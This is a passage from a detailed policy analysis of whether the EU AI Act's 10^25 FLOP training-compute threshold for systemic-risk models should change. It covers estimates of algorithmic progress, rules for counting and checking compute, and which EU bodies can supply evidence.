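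The existing law already allows some of what Ball and Ramakrishnan want. They suggest that a model could trigger duties covering the whole company, and the EU's Code of Practice partly works this way. A provider that signs it adopts a safety and security framework for assessing and reducing risks and assigning responsibility within the company. The Commission could ask for more company-wide precautions in a future version of the Code, but these would still apply only to providers with at least one systemic-risk model.

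## Whether training compute still indicates capability, and which way the number should move

The proposals to raise, keep, lower or supplement the threshold depend on how closely training compute still tracks capability. They also depend on which kind of technical progress matters most for the presumption, because the two examples of such progress in Article 51(3) support moving the threshold in opposite directions.

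Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if the presumption should keep covering the same capabilities. But if it should cover only the leading companies, cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because companies well behind them can now afford 10^25 FLOP too.

Some round numbers illustrate how far apart the results are after three years, starting from the end of 2023. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, the equivalent of the old threshold is:

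10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 4 × 10^23 FLOP

If the threshold instead stays at a tenth of the largest training run, and that run starts at 2 × 10^25 FLOP and grows four- to fivefold a year, the result is between:

2 × 10^25 × 4^3 ÷ 10 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

and

2 × 10^25 × 5^3 ÷ 10 = 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP

A threshold that tracks the largest training run is therefore several hundred times as high as one that tracks a fixed level of capability. Better estimates of the rates change both thresholds but don't make them equal.

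### How fast compute requirements are falling

Researchers often express algorithmic progress as a compute-equivalent gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines this as the compute needed to reach a given performance with one algorithm, divided by the compute needed with a newer one. If the gain is 3, the newer algorithm reaches the same performance with a third of the compute.

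Anson Ho reviews the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026. Some researchers pick a capability level, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure the slope. Others fit a statistical model of compute, capability and release date to a larger set of models. Four of the results are:

- Ho and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models and looked only at pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.
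- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many benchmarks on one capability scale and measures progress on that.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, follows the cheapest model to reach each capability level. Its weighted average is 60-fold a year and its median 16-fold, but its author's overall guess is 20-fold.
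- Ho's own best guess for 2026 is tenfold, including the later stages of training.

The table applies these rates to a 10^25 FLOP threshold over three years. The ranges cover 80% or 95% of the probability, depending on the estimate.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Equivalent threshold after three years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold (1.5 to 64) | 4 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^24 |
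| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold (2 to 50) | 5 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^19 to 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 10^22 | 8 × 10^19 to 1.3 × 10^24 |
| MIRI | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 1.3 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^18 to 1.3 × 10^24 |

These ranges are far too wide to support a particular number, and more data hasn't necessarily narrowed them. The 231-model study's original range, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses, was equivalent to about 1.8- to 6.3-fold a year. A recalculation with updated data widened it to 1.5- to 64-fold.

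Few developers publish their training compute, so a trend may rest on a handful of models. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Repeating that gain every month for a year would give a 244-million-fold (5^12) improvement. Statistical models avoid this problem but need assumptions. The 231-model study implicitly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Ho, who co-wrote it, accepts a colleague's argument that this could have made the growth rate up to nine times too high.

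*The Price of Progress* (2025) uses different data, the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed benchmark score. Dividing out the falling price of hardware leaves an improvement of 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% range of 1.54 to 6.75. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that result alongside Epoch AI's estimate and a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the price data reflect the operations needed to run a model, while Article 51(2) counts the operations needed to train it. Developers can cut the cost of running a model by training a smaller one for longer, which raises training compute.

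### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions whether efficiency improves steadily with time. Its experiments compare the LSTM, an older design for language models, with a modern version of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 FLOP of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

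If this pattern continues up to 10^23 FLOP, the gain exceeds 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the switch to Transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Developers were increasing their compute about fourfold a year over the same period, so most of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new inventions may have come from using these two older ones at larger scale.

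The historical rate at which compute requirements fell could be a poor guide for the threshold. The leading models of 2023 were already Transformers, so nobody could match them with less compute by switching to that architecture. The compute needed for their level of capability may therefore have fallen more slowly since then than the long-run trend suggests.

The evidence for this is also thin. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the main result extrapolates by five orders of magnitude. They did not test improvements in training data, which Ho thinks account for much of the progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out only months after Llama 3.1 405B and performed about as well with less than a tenth of the compute, so large gains were still possible after 2023.

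All the estimates at least imply that the equivalent of 10^25 FLOP is falling. Even the lowest rate in any of the ranges Ho charts, about 1.1-fold a year, would bring it down to 7.5 × 10^24.

### How fast the frontier is moving

Growth at the frontier is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of four- to sixfold. The larger uncertainty is about the biggest run today, since the trend and the public record give very different answers:

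| Basis | Largest run, December 2026 | A tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, growing four- to fivefold a year | 1.3 to 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.3 to 2.5 × 10^26 |
| Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, growing four- to sixfold a year | 3.2 × 10^27 to 1.1 × 10^28 | 3.2 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Grok 4, the largest run known to Epoch AI | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |

Developers may have completed larger runs without disclosing them, and they have the computing capacity to do so. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, it would perform 10^25 operations in under five hours. It would take about four months to perform 6 × 10^27, which is in the middle of the range projected from Gemini Ultra.

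Developers may also have chosen to spend their compute differently. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse this decline. Ho wrote in February that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

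Growth in training compute could also slow. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year and will last about nine months by around 2027, and that runs longer than this make little economic sense. If developers didn't compensate with more chips, compute growth would then drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

Cheaper hardware alone would justify only a small increase. According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, faster than the 35% that Erben and colleagues cite. Keeping the cost of reaching the threshold at its 2023 level would mean raising the threshold to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at Epoch AI's rate, or 2.5 × 10^25 at the 35% rate.

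The cost of training the largest models has grown 3.5-fold a year, or about 43-fold over three years. A threshold that kept pace with those models would mostly track company spending, which fits Article 51(3) poorly.

### Which reading fits the Act

The figures in the table of fixed-capability thresholds are all 3 × 10^24 FLOP or lower, below the current 10^25, while those for a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run are all 5 × 10^25 or higher. Whether the Commission should lower or raise the number therefore depends on whether the threshold is meant to track a fixed level of capability or the largest run. Better measurements could change how far the number should move.

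The Act's definition favours measuring models against the frontier, because it refers to capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. A model that equals the best models of 2023 doesn't meet that description in 2026, however dangerous it may be. The word "recorded" also suggests a comparison with existing models' results, which change as developers release new models.

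Supporters of a fixed level can point to the words "algorithmic improvements" in Article 51(3). If the threshold only had to follow the largest training run, the Commission would seem to have no reason to consider algorithms. The duties also exist to prevent harm, and a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out.

Algorithms do matter for a frontier threshold, though, because developers who train later can match an existing model with less compute. The compute needed to match it is:

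compute used for the leading model ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^(years since its training)

If the leading model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a year ago, a newcomer could match it today with 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 5 × 10^25 if it improves tenfold. Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run therefore allows for about one year of progress at Ho's preferred rate, or two years at threefold. On this reading, the Commission needs to know how much algorithms have improved since developers trained the current leading models, rather than since 2023.

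A fixed-capability threshold would also cover very small models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an unnamed language model with only 1 billion parameters that took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. With a threshold of 4 × 10^23 FLOP, the AI Act would presume that this model has the capabilities of the most advanced ones. At Ho's preferred rate, the threshold would be 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 FLOP that the guidelines treat as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Almost every general-purpose model would then count as posing systemic risk.

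The frontier reading is therefore the better one, and it supports a higher threshold, though how much higher is much less clear. The largest known run supports 5 × 10^25 FLOP, while the long-run trend supports 10^26 or more. If the Commission's main worry is that a fixed level of danger takes less and less compute to reach, capability tests and designation fit the problem better than a lower compute threshold.

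### Whether compute still predicts capability

A compute threshold, however well chosen, is useful only if models above it tend to be more capable than models below it. The link is strong for pre-training, where Ho and colleagues studied 231 models and found that those with more compute made smaller errors in predicting the next token. The link to useful abilities is weaker. According to Erben and colleagues, compute only weakly predicts average performance across many tasks and is unreliable for any single task.

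Newer training methods have further weakened the link between training compute and capability. After pre-training, developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach it to reason step by step. This post-training stage used to be small. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, whereas DeepSeek spent about 20% of the budget for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

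Reasoning training can raise capability by much more than the compute it adds would suggest. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on the GPQA and MATH benchmarks as they would have from roughly ten times more training compute. Epoch AI also reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

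Extra training can also improve small models. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters that improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after extra training that took about 2% of its original compute. They caution that small models still seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones. The example is therefore limited evidence about high-impact capabilities, since specialised training can raise one score while leaving most others low.

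Reasoning models also do more computation each time someone uses them, none of which counts as training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed per use about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more in training. If the reverse also holds, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could compete with one trained with 10^25 or more by using ten times the compute per use. Erben and colleagues would leave this computation outside the threshold because most of it happens after the provider has released the model. That is sensible for a number that providers must calculate in advance, but it means the threshold can miss models that owe part of their capability to computation during use.

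Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. DistilBERT, an early language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model that taught it while using about 3% of the compute, according to Ho. If the same ratio held today, a company could distil a 10^26 FLOP model into one trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The ratio probably wouldn't hold as well for models that do many more things than DistilBERT. Because distillation needs a more capable teacher, it helps companies behind the frontier more than those at it, so it is less of a problem for a threshold that only has to identify frontier models.

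Synthetic data, training material that other models generate, has a similar effect. A developer can use a strong model to write exactly the examples a smaller one needs. Ho thinks such improvements in data may explain much of the recent progress, although some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast gains.

Compute is therefore most useful for comparing models from the same period that were trained in similar ways. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, because it came out years later. Even among models of the same year, a difference of less than about tenfold is weak evidence of which is more capable, and an elevenfold difference can mislead, as it does for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Very low compute is still reasonable evidence that a model isn't among the most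 advanced, but high compute is weaker evidence that a model is, which is a reason to give providers a workable way to rebut the presumption.

### What counts as training compute

How well training compute predicts capability also depends on which operations providers count. Under the Commission's guidelines, they should generally count all operations that contribute to the model's capabilities before release. These include pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the training of any existing models whose parameters the provider merges into the new one. An operation counts the same whether it uses 8-bit or 32-bit numbers.

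Providers may leave out:

- safety tests and other evaluations that don't improve the model
- failed experiments whose results they discard
- the training of a larger model from which they distil the new one
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible

If the synthetic data is not public, the provider must count the compute that generated it, including any output it threw away. This rule can decide whether a model is above the threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which takes 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. It then has a 405-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens of practice problems, and trains the smaller model on the best 1 trillion. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the extra compute is:

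- generation: 2 × (405 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP
- training: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption applies. If the company put the generated data online for anyone to use, the total would be 7 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not apply, even though the model would be the same.

The Commission's exception is practical because providers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text. Erben and colleagues would go further and exclude all reusable synthetic data, partly to avoid treating companies that generate their own differently from those that buy it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

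One proposal would count the compute used to generate data when the data depends on the model being trained and has little use elsewhere. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that learned from games against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so leaving out the search would miss more than 99% of the compute. Reinforcement learning for reasoning works in a broadly similar way, since the model generates many attempts and learns from the good ones.

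The number of models above 10^25 FLOP therefore depends partly on these counting rules. Epoch AI's public estimates don't follow the guidelines exactly, so the Commission would need to recalculate them before using them to choose a new threshold. It would also have to coordinate any changes to the counting rules and the threshold, because changing either can affect whether the presumption covers a given model.

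### Two ways to estimate the total

The guidelines let providers estimate compute from the model or from the hardware. The model-based method is the rule of thumb, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues report that a more detailed calculation, which accounts for the length of the training texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the rule's estimate is only about 6% lower.

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

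training compute = chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve, usually 20% to 60%. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. Suppose they ran for 80 days at 40% utilisation. The estimate would be:

16,384 × (989 × 10^12) × (80 × 86,400) × 0.4 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 18% above the simple rule's result, a good match. But the hardware estimate would be 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 60%.

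Erben and colleagues compared both methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They want providers to report both estimates and the regulator to use an average. Their main text recommends the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean, which can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For example, estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 have a geometric mean just above 10^25 and a harmonic mean just below it.

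The guidelines let providers choose a single method to estimate training compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. For any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. This margin of error matters little when the Commission is choosing between 10^25 and 10^26, but it makes small adjustments to the threshold rather pointless.

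### Checking a declared figure

The AI Office can use each method to check the other. If the company with 16,384 chips declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP for its 80-day run, its chips would have run at only 8% of their peak speed, and the Office could ask why. To make a false total look plausible, the company would also have to misstate the number of chips, the length of the run or the utilisation, and keep those answers consistent with its other documents.

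Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold gap between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That seems too lenient, because honest estimates by the two methods rarely differ by more than a factor of two, yet the company in this example would have understated its compute fivefold without reaching the limit. The Office could ask for an explanation when the gap exceeds twofold and keep the tenfold limit for formally suspecting non-compliance.

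The Act also requires providers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models, which the Office could use to estimate chip-hours and check the declared compute. But the provider supplies the energy figures too, so a careful fraud could make them match a false compute figure. Confirmation would have to come from someone else, such as the cloud company that rented out the chips or an employee who reports a false declaration. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, which makes it harder for the EU to compel cloud companies to answer.

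They also propose estimating compute from benchmark results, so that a model which performs unusually well for its declared compute would prompt an investigation. This assumes that compute predicts capability, which newer training methods have made less certain. DeepSeek-V3 would have looked suspicious on this test. An unusual result would still be useful, because the provider may have under-reported its compute or the model may be efficient enough to justify designation, and the Office should want to look at the model in either case.

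Undeclared training runs are harder to find. The Office could use public announcements to start a register of large computing clusters, then ask their owners what they trained. For models already on the EU market, it can more simply request the technical documentation. This must state the computational resources used, whether or not the provider thinks the model crossed the threshold.

### Experiments that could narrow the uncertainty

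Most estimates of algorithmic progress compare models that differ in many ways at once. Controlled experiments can separate the causes. Researchers would train models using 2023 and 2026 methods with the same amount of compute, then repeat this at several scales and with individual techniques removed. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that such experiments are now the best way to improve on the existing data.

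Erben and colleagues consider training with both sets of methods prohibitively expensive at the scale of frontier models. They cite a 2024 estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training costs about $7 million. At that rate, a single run the size of Grok 4 would cost around $350 million, while a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $700,000. Training with both sets of methods at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.6 million in total. Staff, data and failed runs would add to this, but chips have become cheaper since 2024.

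Experiments at about 10^24 FLOP would be far larger than the 10^18 FLOP runs behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They would show whether the advantage of newer methods keeps growing with scale, and researchers would need to extrapolate only one order of magnitude to reach the current threshold. Researchers could also add reasoning training and distillation to some of the models to measure how much capability each technique adds per FLOP.

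It is less certain that smaller experiments would capture the most important techniques. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, or on eight H100 chips. This suggests that researchers could test many improvements with little compute. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by University of Chicago researchers which found that the largest historical advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A programme of small experiments might therefore underestimate the few large gains, even if it measured the many small ones well.

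The researchers would also need to know which methods developers are using in 2026. DeepSeek and Meta have published much of their methods for the models Barnett studied, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most of theirs secret. Experiments with published methods would therefore give a lower limit on how efficient the leading developers have become.

For a threshold that follows the frontier, the efficiency gains of the past year or two and the compute developers used for the current leading models matter most. Only the developers know the compute figure precisely, and no experiment can determine it.

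## Who can supply the evidence

Developers hold the most accurate compute figures, but they also have the most to gain or lose from a new threshold. The Commission can check those figures with its own staff, its science service and three advisory bodies, or compare them with independent researchers' published estimates. The law limits what the Commission can demand from companies and how much of their data it can cite in public.

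### Providers

The Commission receives some data without asking, because providers must notify it of each model that crosses 10^25 FLOP and estimate the model's compute. These notifications should give it a better count of systemic-risk models on the EU market than any public database, since few developers of closed models disclose their compute. But they don't cover most models below 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission would have to study before lowering the threshold.

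Technical documentation fills part of this gap, because Article 53 requires it for general-purpose models both above and below the threshold. It must include the number of parameters and the computing resources and time used for training, and providers must give it to the AI Office on request. Providers of systemic-risk models must also include their evaluation results.

The main exception is for open-source models, whose providers don't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. This is a problem because efficient open models are among the best evidence against raising the threshold. But their developers often publish the parameter and token counts, as DeepSeek did, and the Commission can calculate the compute from those.

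For other information, the Commission can send providers a formal request. *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers the provider's documentation and anything else "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". A question about how a company calculated its compute clearly qualifies. Questions about how much less compute the company needs today than in 2023 for the same result, or what it spends on evaluations, are harder to justify because the answers would not show whether it had complied. The Commission could ask these questions informally, but providers could decline to answer, and the fines for misleading answers apply only to formal requests.

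It is less clear whether the Commission can reuse answers about compliance to choose a new threshold. Article 91 does not forbid this, but each request must state its purpose, so the Commission would be safer if it mentioned the threshold review in the original request.

The Commission could also make providers' figures easier to compare. Article 53(5) lets it adopt a delegated act specifying how providers should measure and calculate the quantities in their documentation, including compute. Under the current guidelines, each provider chooses its own method. A delegated act would face the same objection period as a new threshold, so the Commission would have to start early for the results to be useful.

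Providers' interests differ. A company whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP would escape the presumption if the threshold rose to 10^26, so it has a reason to stress its compliance costs and play down its model's abilities. A company that trains with 10^27 FLOP would gain relief only for its older models and might prefer its smaller competitors to stay covered. The Commission should compare answers from companies in both positions and give more weight to statements that go against a company's interest.

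### The AI Office's own evaluations

The AI Office can also test models itself under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it can do so only to check a provider's compliance when information requests have not produced enough information, or to investigate the risks of a model that already counts as posing systemic risk.

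The Commission could use its power to investigate systemic risk to obtain the missing tests of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but only while the presumption covers those models or the Commission has designated them individually.

Models below 10^25 FLOP are harder to test under Article 92. The Office would have to rely on the compliance ground, for example to check whether a provider should have notified it of a model with high-impact capabilities. But it does not need its legal powers to run benchmarks on a model it can download or buy access to.

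The Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations on 20 July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). When the Commission requests access, its decision must specify the technical means and the deadline. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (its parameters), its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, even if this exceeds the access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the Commission's activity. This would help keep benchmark questions secret from the provider, which could otherwise train its next model on them.

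These powers are better suited to measuring capability than compute. The rule of thumb for estimating compute requires both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. The Office can count a model's parameters from its weights, but it still depends on training records to find out how many tokens the developer used.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests, and it may choose members of the scientific panel without a separate call for applicants. When it assesses their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the people with the most practical experience, because developers are the main customers for evaluations of unreleased models.

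Providers also hire their own outside evaluators, and the AI Office is working out how to judge them. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposed system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence at a workshop in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. If the Office adopts such scores, it could give more weight to results from well-qualified evaluators and repeat fewer tests itself.

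The AI Office will need to use its staff sparingly. Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit, and on Kumar and Manning's median forecast each would have about two models to cover at the end of 2026. The Digital Omnibus added a rule that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but the rule is subject to the normal budget procedure and guarantees no particular number of posts. The same law, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, made the Office solely responsible for supervising many AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, so some of any new staff will probably go to that work.

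The Office could learn a lot by testing a sample of ten models in the same way, five just above 10^25 FLOP and five near 10^26. A threshold review doesn't require testing every model above the threshold.

### The Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the easiest source to use, because it is part of the Commission, which can use it without a formal request. After the political agreement of December 2023, the JRC began an internal study of the rules on general-purpose models with two outside experts. They concluded that the subject needed more scientific work. From September 2024 to June 2025, the JRC managed a pool of 15 external experts, working closely with the AI Office. The pool commented on the Commission's guidelines and wrote the six studies that the JRC published in October 2025.

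The pool had expertise but little company data. Erben and colleagues write that, among the developers of recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or use of compute. They based much of their guidance on limited data and informal discussions with employees of AI companies. They say they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. The pool finished its work 18 months ago, so their recommendation of 10^26 FLOP needs to be checked again.

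The JRC has left the collection open to further studies. It could commission an update and let the experts use the AI Office's notifications if they accepted confidentiality duties. The experts could then apply their methods to the data they lacked before.

### The scientific panel

Under Article 68, the scientific panel advises and supports the AI Office, particularly on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out how the panel works. The panel has up to 60 members, whom the Commission appoints for renewable two-year terms. Members must not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

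The panel's tasks include advising on the classification of systemic-risk models and helping to develop benchmarks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). An opinion on the 10^25 FLOP threshold would fit under either task, although Article 68 does not mention the threshold.

The AI Office can ask the panel for an opinion. National market surveillance authorities can ask the panel for support through the Office, but only for their own enforcement work, which is unlikely to involve the threshold. The regulation gives Parliament, the Council and companies no right to request an opinion.

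Members can also start work without being asked, but the Commission pays rapporteurs (the members who lead a task) and contributors only for tasks the AI Office has requested. An unrequested study of the threshold would therefore be unpaid, which matters if it requires weeks of data analysis.

The panel's rapporteur can ask for a provider to be sent a formal information request if at least a third of the members, currently 20 of 60, support it. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information. The AI Office decides within two weeks and can refuse.

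A request on the panel's behalf may be the best legal route to data on algorithmic efficiency. It must serve one of the panel's tasks, such as advising on classification, whereas an ordinary request for information beyond the documentation must serve to assess a provider's compliance. But only a formally appointed rapporteur can use this route, so members who start a study on their own initiative may need the Commission's cooperation first. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may then see the data, so the other 57 members would have to judge an opinion without seeing the figures behind it.

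The panel can also hold hearings with stakeholders. Three members can request one through the chair, and the conclusions must be public. A hearing on the threshold would let companies and researchers challenge each other's evidence before the Commission chooses a number, and it would fit the engagement that recital 111 describes.

### Alerts about one model and advice on the threshold

The panel's strongest formal power is to issue a qualified alert about an individual model. It can do so if it suspects that the model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for a systemic-risk model. At least 31 of the 60 members must agree, and the panel must include its reasons and the relevant facts in the alert.

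The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it. If it decides to act, it informs the AI Board and can request information, evaluate the model or require measures. The Commission may also designate the model, but this would not change the threshold.

The panel could also give general advice, such as recommending that the threshold be raised to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, without making allegations against any company. The implementing regulation sets no deadline for the AI Office to respond and does not oblige the Commission to follow the advice. The Office must publish the panel's opinion, except for parts that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the Union's strategic interests. Publication might put some pressure on the Commission to explain its reasons if it disagreed.

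Alerts could still contribute to a threshold review if they accumulated. For example, ten well-founded alerts in a year about models below 10^25 FLOP would be evidence of a pattern.

### What the panel has done since June 2026

The Commission appointed the panel and the advisory forum on 1 June 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Most members work in academia, and the Commission lists compute measurement among their areas of expertise.

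Some members have already taken positions on the threshold. Marius Hobbhahn co-wrote the JRC study that proposes a capability score, and press reports in 2025 named Yoshua Bengio among the experts who wanted the threshold revised. This doesn't disqualify them, since experts tend to have opinions on their subject, but the Commission could not present their support for a change as a new and independent judgement.

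On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed whether people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Afterwards the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. It could presumably suggest questions about training compute in the same way, if the Office wanted them.

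The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists five areas in which members discussed the scope of their initial work on 23 November: evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The list does not include the threshold.

The AI Office invited members to propose further topics, so they could still propose the threshold. Their work on evaluations may help indirectly, for example by identifying tests that distinguish the most advanced models from the rest. The current members' terms end in mid-2028, a few months before the Commission must report on its power to change the threshold.

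### The AI Board

Under Articles 65 and 66, the AI Board advises the Commission and helps member states apply the Act consistently. It can issue recommendations and written opinions on any matter relevant to the Act's implementation, at the Commission's request or on its own initiative. The Commission says the Board's responsibilities include discussing draft delegated acts, though this is separate from the required consultation of member-state experts.

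The Board is a good source for what governments want and for their experience enforcing the Act. It has no compute data of its own, and some governments have an interest in protecting particular companies. If the Board recommended a higher threshold, the Commission would still need technical evidence that the change was necessary.

The Board met most recently on 18 November 2026. Uuk's summary of the meeting includes a review of technological developments but no discussion of the threshold. The next meeting should be in early March 2027. If the Commission wanted the Board's opinion before publishing a draft in February, it would have to ask for one in writing or arrange an extra meeting.

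### The advisory forum

Under Article 67, the Board or the Commission can ask the advisory forum for an opinion. Unlike the Board and the panel, the forum has no explicit right to issue opinions unasked. However, it must publish an annual report on its activities, and its members can respond to public consultations on their own.

GRIP's *EU appoints members to AI Act scientific and advisory groups* puts the forum's membership at 174 experts. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas, who represents a Portuguese technology cooperative, notes that OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic are members. These companies could report what the systemic-risk duties cost them, and the forum's civil-society groups could challenge their figures.

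Forum members receive no funding for their work, abeldantas writes, so companies can send paid staff with a team behind them while smaller organisations struggle to spare the time. A cost estimate from the forum might therefore reflect the companies' view simply because nobody else had time to check it. The Commission could reduce this risk by requesting itemised costs and paying an independent reviewer to check them.

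The threshold does not seem to be on the forum's agenda either. At its second meeting, on 16 November, the forum discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for its advice, according to Uuk.

### Independent researchers

The Commission needs no legal power to use public research, and it can fund more. Epoch AI's database is the obvious starting point for model counts and compute estimates. Its main advantage is that anyone can check the sources and assumptions and redo the calculations. University groups can also run controlled experiments to measure how fast algorithms are improving, since providers have no duty to run them.

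The public data is weakest for the models that matter most. Researchers have to infer the compute used for closed models from clues such as the size of a company's data centres or the model's performance, and Epoch AI gives no figure for several leading models. The Commission would also have to adjust the data to the EU market and its own counting rules.

Epoch AI's database, Kumar and Manning's forecast and the JRC compute study would look like three independent sources if cited together, but a mistake in the shared database could affect all of them. Jaime Sevilla, one of Erben's co-authors on the JRC study, also co-founded Epoch AI.

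### Company figures or public estimates

The civil-society open letter of November 2026 argues that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and Abeldantas shares this concern. The concern is reasonable, because a threshold based only on such declarations would depend on the honesty of the companies it regulates.

Public estimates avoid that conflict of interest, but their errors can be large enough to change whether a model appears to exceed a threshold, as with Claude Opus 4 and 10^26 FLOP. A false declaration to the Commission can at least lead to a fine.

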